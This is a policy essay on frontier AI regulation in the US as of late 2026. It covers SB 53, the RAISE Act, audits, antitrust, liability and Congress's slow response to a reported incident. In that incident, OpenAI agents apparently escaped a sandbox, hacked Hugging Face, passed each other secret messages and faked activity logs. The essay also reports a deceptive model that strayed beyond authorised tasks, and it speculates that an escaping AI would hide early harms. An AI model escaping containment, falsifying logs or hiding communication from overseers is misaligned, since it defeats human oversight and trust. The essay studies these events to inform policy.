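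California's SB 53 took effect less than a year after it was proposed. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a legislator proposed it on January 7, 2025 and Governor Newsom signed it on September 29. It took effect three months later, on January 1, 2026. The EU's duties on general-purpose models, by comparison, began to apply almost 14 months after the AI Act was signed, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. SB 53 could take effect so soon because it required little that was new. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which the leading ones already did voluntarily. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost provisions on safety and liability after lobbying by the technology industry.

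New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | In force January 1, 2026 | In force January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
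| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | California's attorney general | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Outside audits | Compulsory every year | Optional | Optional |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |

### Who reads the reports, and who can act on them

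Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it. Normally every three months, it also receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. It can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law does not let it order a company to do anything. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much about every ten minutes. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outside researchers cannot study them to make up for a lack of official expertise. The public will get only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

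New York has planned better for the work. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the new office can write regulations, including ones that require more information after an incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers' fees will fund the office. Its budget therefore depends less on the legislature, but it still has to find people who understand frontier models.

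Winter and Bullock think state governments generally lack the capacity to handle detailed, sensitive reports securely or make much use of them, and would give that job to the federal government. California's record supports their doubts. *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a 2023 law that told the state's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system in state agencies. The department polled the agencies in two emails and reported that there were none. Yet the state's unemployment agency was using an algorithm to score how likely applicants were to be committing fraud. Under SB 53, the same department must advise the legislature by January 1, 2027 on whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

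### What happened when a model escaped

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

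Most of the law's definitions clearly did not apply. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the harm from a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The last category is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that investigators from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so a regulator could have argued that this category applied. But the investigators published their findings in late August, after the state had given its view.

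A well-staffed office might have asked OpenAI for those logs in July, but SB 53 leaves it to the developer to recognise and report an incident. New York's 72-hour limit will be stricter, and starts once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. But New York's definition of an incident is very close to California's, so an escape that hurt nobody might still go unreported.

Outsiders can sometimes spot a violation before the state does. In September the Midas Project, a private watchdog, said OpenAI had released new models without publishing the assessment of "loss of control" risks it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The best feature of the transparency laws is that anyone can compare what a company published with what it promised. But only the attorney general can seek a penalty. He has announced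 an investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

SB 53 also requires large developers to obey their own published frameworks, which turns their promises into legal duties. A company can avoid a burdensome duty by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. According to a Future of Life Institute index cited in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all already weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger points.

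California can still improve the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, calls the law a critical first step but says the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The law's supporters also need Congress not to override it. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that overriding such state laws generally requires federal legislation.

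### Private auditors

Outside auditors could check whether a company follows its own framework, so the state would not need to hire many experts. California legislators added yearly audits to SB 53 in July 2025. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for a State Assembly committee, but the final law left them out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that New York also dropped mandatory audits after fierce opposition, while Illinois kept them in its SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact a law on frontier models.

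Other proposals go further and let private bodies set the rules as well. These independent verification organisations also appear in the federal licensing bills. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which government sets the goals and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in which a developer that passes gets protection from some lawsuits. A developer that fails could keep selling its model without that protection.

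Winter and Bullock support the basic idea but point out that both proposals rely on a highly competent, well-funded government office to approve the private regulators and remove bad ones. Without such an office, companies would tend to choose whichever regulator was easiest to satisfy. Accounting has had this problem. In 2000, the firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the next year, and Congress then created a board to supervise auditors of public companies. A September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, proposes instead that a neutral body accredit AI auditors and assign them to companies, though someone would still have to make companies accept the auditors they were assigned.

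Outside investigators without legal powers see only what a company lets them see. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Their findings were still valuable, but the investigators could not determine whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests earlier.

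The White House has arranged audits much faster than any legislature. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 93 days after the signing. The California committee had wanted to wait until 2030.

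Under the accord, minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so auditors who start on time will have no common standard to apply. It is also unclear who, if anyone, has to approve the auditors. Failing an audit would not by itself break any law, because the commitments are voluntary. The administration could put pressure on a company that failed, and companies would take that seriously after the June order against Anthropic. But enforcement would then depend on whether the president wanted to act, and on a legal power that might not fit the problem.

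### When companies hold back

A company can hold back a model without waiting for a government to act. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The model had reportedly been more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI found the problem and cancelled the release without a law or a government order.

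This is evidence that company restraint can work, and a company can act faster than a regulator could. But OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it gave up only several weeks of sales. A company might behave differently if the delay were a year and its rivals kept going. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally, and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

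Safety may also require every leading company to hold back. Suppose that each of the six companies in the accord would hold back a dangerous model with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All six would do so with a probability of only

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53.$$

If the companies all agreed to hold back, each would have less reason to fear falling behind. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and good motives may not exempt them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a belief that competition is dangerous is not a defence.

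Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim may fail because courts usually want evidence of an agreement, not just similar public statements. An explicit pact to delay models would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

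Permission could come as guidance from the Justice Department or an exemption from Congress. The department could say what it considers legal, as it and the Federal Trade Commission did in 2014 for sharing information about cyber threats. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Winter and Bullock would accept either guidance or a legal "safe harbour" for sharing specific kinds of safety information. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. An exemption would give companies firmer protection, but Congress passed one for sharing cyber threat information only in December 2015, four years after House members introduced an early bill on the subject. An exemption for delaying products would presumably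 be harder to pass.

### Lawsuits and insurance

If companies have to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to be careful even when no regulator is watching. Legislators don't have to predict which precautions will matter, because each company can work that out for itself. Winter and Bullock consider liability one of the main pressures on AI developers to avoid mass harm, though they doubt current law is strong enough and want legislatures to reform it.

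The pressure weakens as the harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If an accident has probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, and the company's assets are *A*, the most it can expect to pay is

$$p \times \min(H, A).$$

A company with $500 billion in assets that risked causing $5 trillion in damage would therefore face at most a tenth of the expected cost and have no financial reason to prevent the rest. Lawsuits can also take many years. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, and the Supreme Court did not settle the punitive damages until June 2008.

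Compulsory insurance could help with both problems. Insurers pay claims from money they have already set aside, and they can refuse to cover careless companies or charge them more. But they need past losses to set a price, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. Insurers had the same difficulty with nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so in 1957 Congress pledged up to $500 million of public money on top of that and capped the industry's total liability. A similar scheme for AI would need a new law and officials who could judge the risk to taxpayers.

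### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend the time learning how to regulate well. The proposal rests on four assumptions: AI could transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years; nobody knows how this will happen or how best to respond; a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight; and the institutions for that oversight take years to build. On these assumptions, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

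Winter and Bullock would start by getting the government more information about AI companies. They want federal protection for whistleblowers and a reporting rule similar to one proposed under President Biden, which officials dropped after Trump revoked the order it was based on. That rule would have had about five companies each email the government their test results and security measures every few months. Winter and Bullock would also give CAISI a permanent legal basis, a wider mandate and more money, and create a "reserve corps" of outside experts for emergencies. Agencies would define which models the rules cover, because they can update a definition faster than legislators can.

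The "radical" part is the budget. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount, because even a 5% chance of making the transition go better would justify the cost, so any spending below a twentieth of the expected benefit is worthwhile. This is persuasive about money, but governments also have to attract scarce specialists and get legislators' attention, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Agencies also don't always do the jobs they already have. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

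*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, makes a similar case for the federal government. It divides preparedness into noticing new AI capabilities and understanding their risks ("situational awareness"), changing the rules quickly when the evidence changes ("policy agility"), and containing the damage when something goes wrong ("incident response"). It recommends making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks, preparing contingency plans, running regular exercises with companies, and reviewing each incident afterwards. It also recommends that officials plan how to make testing and information sharing compulsory if voluntary cooperation proves inadequate.

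The three abilities are most useful together. The June order against Anthropic was quick, for example, but officials had no agreed way to judge the danger.

Winter and Bullock deliberately do not recommend wider emergency powers, though an emergency might require them. They worry that a government could use such powers to entrench itself or punish opponents, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. That fear is reasonable, but a government that followed their advice might understand a dangerous model very well and still have no clear legal power to stop it.

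The strongest objection to both plans is that a government may fail to act even when it is prepared to. Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantial complaints about the fund manager Bernard Madoff, who was running the largest Ponzi scheme in history. The agency had the legal power, trained investigators and, in the later complaints, a detailed explanation of why Madoff's returns were impossible. It opened inquiries and closed them without finding the fraud, which came out only when Madoff confessed to his sons. The FAA likewise had the power to ground the 737 MAX and an alarming forecast of its own, but it left the plane flying. AI companies are richer and better connected than Madoff was, and officials who stopped a popular model because of a forecast would immediately face complaints that the harm might never have happened.

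A partial remedy is to decide in advance. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a dangerous test. Officials would then have to justify inaction rather than action. They would still have to decide whether a model had met the condition, and companies would dispute it. Legislators would also have to pass the rule while the danger still looked hypothetical, and members of Congress criticized SB 1047 for addressing hypothetical dangers.

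## Whether a crisis makes governments fast enough

People who defend ambitious AI safety plans argue that governments, though usually slow, move within weeks once something frightens them. On this view, the decades Congress spent on hacking or privacy are weak evidence of what it would do after an AI disaster. MIRI and Scott Alexander both defend having a pause plan ready for this reason.

### Kingdon's policy windows

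The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known version of this idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately. In one, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster. In another, specialists work on proposals, usually for years before anyone in power wants them. In the third, the political mood changes through elections, campaigns or public opinion. Major change becomes likely when a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window. Windows tend to close soon, because attention moves on, a first attempt fails, or people feel they have dealt with the problem.

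American gun laws show that a crisis alone is not enough to make a government act quickly. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Connecticut. Senators from both parties had a proposal for wider background checks by April, but it got 54 votes and needed 60. In May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Texas, and President Biden signed a narrower gun law 32 days later. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) lists that law among the recent bipartisan ones that followed crises. Any estimate of how often crises lead to laws should also count the earlier failure.

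The theory is hard to test, since anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying the window was never open. It also implies, and this should worry supporters of AI plans, that the law passed after a disaster may not be the one needed, because advocates attach the proposal they already have to whatever problem turns up.

### Three fast responses

Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, went bankrupt on September 15, 2008. Eighteen days later President Bush signed a law that let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on rescuing the financial system. In April two Treasury officials had written a ten-page memo, known as "Break the Glass", on how to use public money if the banks got into worse trouble. But the Treasury had no bill ready. The text it sent to Congress on September 20 was three pages long and would have stopped courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House rejected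 a longer version on September 29 by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 share index fell almost 9% that day, and the House passed a revised bill on October 3.

The Treasury abandoned the law's main idea almost at once. It had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but this would have taken too long, so on October 14 it announced that it would instead buy up to $250 billion of bank shares, which the law's loose wording allowed. Congress tightened the weak limits on bankers' pay the following February. The Congressional Budget Office later put the net cost at about $31 billion, and the banking system survived, so the rescue mostly worked as an emergency measure. But it did little to change the rules that had let banks take such risks. Congress changed them in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed, and regulators then spent years writing the detailed rules.

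The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Officials could write it quickly because the Justice Department had wanted many of the act's surveillance powers for years, including some that Congress had rejected. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a negotiated version, but House leaders replaced it with a text that most members had no time to read. The act did address one real problem, the legal barriers that kept intelligence officers and criminal investigators from sharing information.

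Legislators knew they were hurrying, so they set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made 14 permanent. Under one of the other two, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. The public learned of this in 2013. An official oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation, and in May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the act had never authorised it. Congress ended the programme a month later, more than thirteen years after passing the law.

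Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, is the most encouraging of the three cases. The administration announced it on May 15, 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine 210 days later. Almost everything the programme needed already existed. A 2004 law let the FDA authorise medicines in an emergency, a 2005 law could protect manufacturers from lawsuits, and an agency that Congress created in 2006 had experience paying companies for medical countermeasures. The Defense Department handled contracts and logistics. Scientists had worked on mRNA vaccines and coronavirus proteins for years. Officials paid several companies to start manufacturing before their trials finished, which risked public money but didn't shorten the trials.

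The programme did worse at delivery. Its leaders had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than three million had received a dose by then. State health departments had to organise the last stage, and Congress approved most of the money for it only in late December. A contractor in Baltimore also contaminated a batch of about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. In early 2021 the next administration opened federal vaccination sites and put Johnson & Johnson in charge of the Baltimore plant.

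If governments responded to an AI disaster as fast as Congress did in 2001 or 2008, METR's doubling time would hardly matter. At that rate, the length of task AI can manage would grow by about 10% in the 18 days Congress took in 2008 and 27% in the 45 days it took in 2001.

But all three responses gave powerful organisations something they wanted. Banks got money, security agencies got powers, and drug companies got orders and legal protection. Most AI safety plans would take something away from some of the richest companies in the world, so Dodd-Frank is a closer comparison than the bank rescue. The 1938 drug safety law restrained an industry and still took only eight months, but drug makers then mattered much less to the economy than AI companies do now.

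Warp Speed also depended on more than a ready text. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) designs a "pause button" for large training runs but acknowledges that some of its mechanisms, especially the changes to chips, are not ready to use. If a crisis gave governments only a few weeks to act, nobody could design and install new hardware in that time.

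### British pandemic planning

Britain had prepared for a pandemic for years, and in October 2019 an international index of health security ranked it second in the world. Pandemic influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but the plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus. The 2011 national strategy assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with deaths, and included little on mass testing or lockdowns. In February 2020 the public health agency could trace the contacts of only about five new cases a week. It gave up community tracing on March 12.

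After a large exercise in 2016, British officials drafted an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic. They adapted it for COVID-19, and Parliament passed it in six days. Ministers ordered the first lockdown under a public health act from 1984. The government had legal power and, by late March, the will to use it, but it was held back by a lack of tests and contact tracers, which take longer to acquire than a law. The 2016 exercise had indicated that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. By mid-2020 officials had completed fewer than half of its recommendations, partly because their staff had been busy preparing to leave the European Union without a deal. A public inquiry under Heather Hallett, a former judge, concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

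Later parts of the response went much better. Britain's regulator authorised a COVID-19 vaccine on December 2, 2020, before any other Western country's did. So a government that does badly in the first weeks of a crisis can do well by the tenth month, but that would help little if an AI system copied itself to other servers in the first week.

Governments often make the mistake of preparing for the last crisis. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios that shaped American emergency planning concerned terrorism. They also note that Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which would exclude many of the AI risks that safety plans address. If the first AI disaster is a cyberattack, governments will probably get better at stopping cyberattacks, but the next disaster may involve a pathogen.

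### Congress after OpenAI's disclosure

The events of 2026 directly test how Congress responds to alarming news about AI. This table measures time from OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | 0 | OpenAI's disclosure |
| July 23 | 2 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| September 15 | 56 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their testing bill |
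| September 29 | 70 | Senator Cruz blocks a safety bill; AI companies sign the White House accord |
| November 3 | 105 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| December 2–3 | 134–135 | Sponsors publish the SAFE AI Act and introduce the MONITOR Act |
| December 4 | 136 | No frontier AI law has passed |

Congress passed the bank rescue within 18 days of the start of the crisis that prompted it, the PATRIOT Act within 45 days and the Radio Act within 120. At METR's rate, the length of task that AI can manage would double in 136 days.

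Congress had plenty of AI bills to consider. The FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a draft from June, so the breach can't have inspired it. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

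Pressure rose sharply in September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own products posed existential risks. Technology executives were also asking for rules, but their warnings ran into "political intransigence in Washington", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that Congress could not "delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer". Their bill to require federal testing was already almost a year old, so in Kingdon's terms the problem had met a ready proposal.

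Top political leaders were unwilling to act. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Republican senators barely discussed the subject at their policy lunch that day.

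On September 16, seven weeks before the midterm elections, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the vote as "essentially shut". Republican Senator John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass a short bill requiring companies to have a kill switch under their own control. He thought a larger AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably after them.

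The elections brought in a majority more willing to act, but it will not take over until January 3, 2027. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats have been debating how to set rules quickly in the new Congress. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI. He also wanted Democrats to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in control. Chris Van Hollen made AI safety part of his campaign against Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership, which would have been hard to imagine a year or two earlier. He promised compulsory independent evaluations and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

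### What stood in the way

A bill normally needs support from a committee chair and then from the leaders who decide what reaches the floor. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had been working on an AI safety bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on September 29 that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the elections.

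Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to bypass the committee the same day. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. Cruz argued that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that Congress should not legislate "hastily", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His concern about haste was reasonable, as the PATRIOT Act showed, but his own bill, which he had worked on for months, was not yet public.

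The Senate's 60-vote threshold will still apply after the majority changes. Democrats expect to hold at most 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to end debate on a bill. They could pass some spending with a simple majority through a special budget procedure. That might help pay for CAISI's testers, but the procedure's rules would almost certainly exclude a licensing system. Democrats could also vote to abolish the threshold, but the president could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the Senate that is 67 votes if all members vote, so Democrats would need at least eleven Republicans.

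Trump may not stay opposed to legislation. Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, he signed the accord with the AI companies, and in a joint statement that day he and the executives agreed that it "may make sense to codify" their commitments over time. If he kept blocking legislation until his term ends in January 2029, METR's measure would double almost six more times between December 4, 2026, and then.

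Preemption divides people who otherwise agree that Congress should act. Cruz wants a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, while Cantwell opposes overriding those laws if the federal standard is weak. The December bills protect stronger state laws, which may therefore lose them Republican votes. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version, though Hashim and colleagues report that he and Lori Trahan are still talking.

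Congress also had little time left to act. The House was due to leave in mid-September for a recess until after the elections, and some Democrats asked Johnson to delay it until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. After the elections, only the "lame duck" weeks remained before the old Congress ended. Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's Democratic sponsor, will have more influence from January, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post (unopposed, according to Broadband Breakfast). But the new leaders will also have other work. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists investigations that members have promised into subjects including Nvidia, data centres and the Commerce Department.

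A new committee might help members learn, but it is weak evidence that Congress will act quickly. The House had a bipartisan AI task force in the previous Congress, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. Its 24 members published 89 recommendations in December 2024, and two years later Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models.

### Warnings and catastrophes

Congress might still act quickly after a catastrophe. The breaches of 2026 did limited harm, and nobody is known to have died in them, but a much worse event could overcome most of these obstacles in days. In 2008 the House reversed itself within four days because its members saw what their first vote had done to the markets. Senator Brian Schatz, who supports binding rules and cosponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" involving AI happened before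 the elections. Otherwise, even he thought the subject could wait for the lame-duck session.

The 2026 record is better evidence about how governments respond to warnings. Despite public incidents, alarmed employees, companies asking for regulation and several finished bills, Congress had not passed a law after 136 days. MIRI's agreement and Plan A both depend on leaders responding to this sort of evidence. One failure does not mean that warnings never work, and 136 days is a short time to pass a major law. The bills had also become stronger by December, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very good sign.

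The executive branch was faster and had the White House accord by day 70. But according to Kingdon, a policy window can close because people feel they have dealt with the problem. When reporters asked Johnson about legislation on September 29, he praised the industry's statement of principles and did not commit to any bill. The voluntary accord may have made a binding law less likely, at least for a while.

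South Korea is a more hopeful example of learning from a limited disaster. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then changed its laws so that officials could use unapproved tests in an emergency and trace infected people more easily. When COVID-19 arrived, South Korea had a test in use by early February 2020, and it kept deaths low for two years. But MERS was a harsher lesson than the 2026 breaches, because it killed people and closed thousands of schools. It also closely resembled COVID-19, whereas an AI incident may not resemble the crisis that follows it.

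### If the first disaster cannot be undone

A plan that waits for a catastrophe needs a particular kind of catastrophe, one bad enough to change politics but mild enough to leave a working government and time to use it. Suppose that disasters of this kind happen at random at a rate of *m* per year, and irreversible ones at a rate of *c* per year. Suppose also that a government needs *L* years after the first recoverable disaster to bring effective rules into force, and that those rules then work perfectly. The chance that the plan succeeds is

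$$\frac{m}{m+c}\,e^{-cL}.$$

The fraction is the chance that a recoverable disaster comes before an irreversible one, and the second term is the chance that no irreversible disaster happens while the government is responding.

Nobody knows the real rates, but invented ones show how the formula behaves. If *m* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.05, a recoverable disaster comes first 80% of the time. With a delay of 30 months, which is what the SAFE AI Act would take if Congress needed a year to pass it, the plan succeeds about 71% of the time. Cutting the delay to 45 days, as with the PATRIOT Act, raises this to just under 80%. Reacting faster can't raise it above 80%, because in the remaining cases the first disaster is unrecoverable. Only rules in force before that disaster can help in those cases.

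The formula probably overstates how well such plans would work, because it assumes that the risk of an irreversible disaster stays constant while the government prepares. If AI systems become more capable in those 30 months, that risk will probably rise.

One reason to expect a recoverable disaster first is that small accidents are far more common than large ones in most industries. The breaches of 2026 fit that pattern, but some AI risks may not. An engineered pathogen could spread around the world from its first release, and so could the weights of a dangerous model. An AI system trying to escape human control would also have a reason to avoid causing a small disaster first, since that would alert the people able to stop it.
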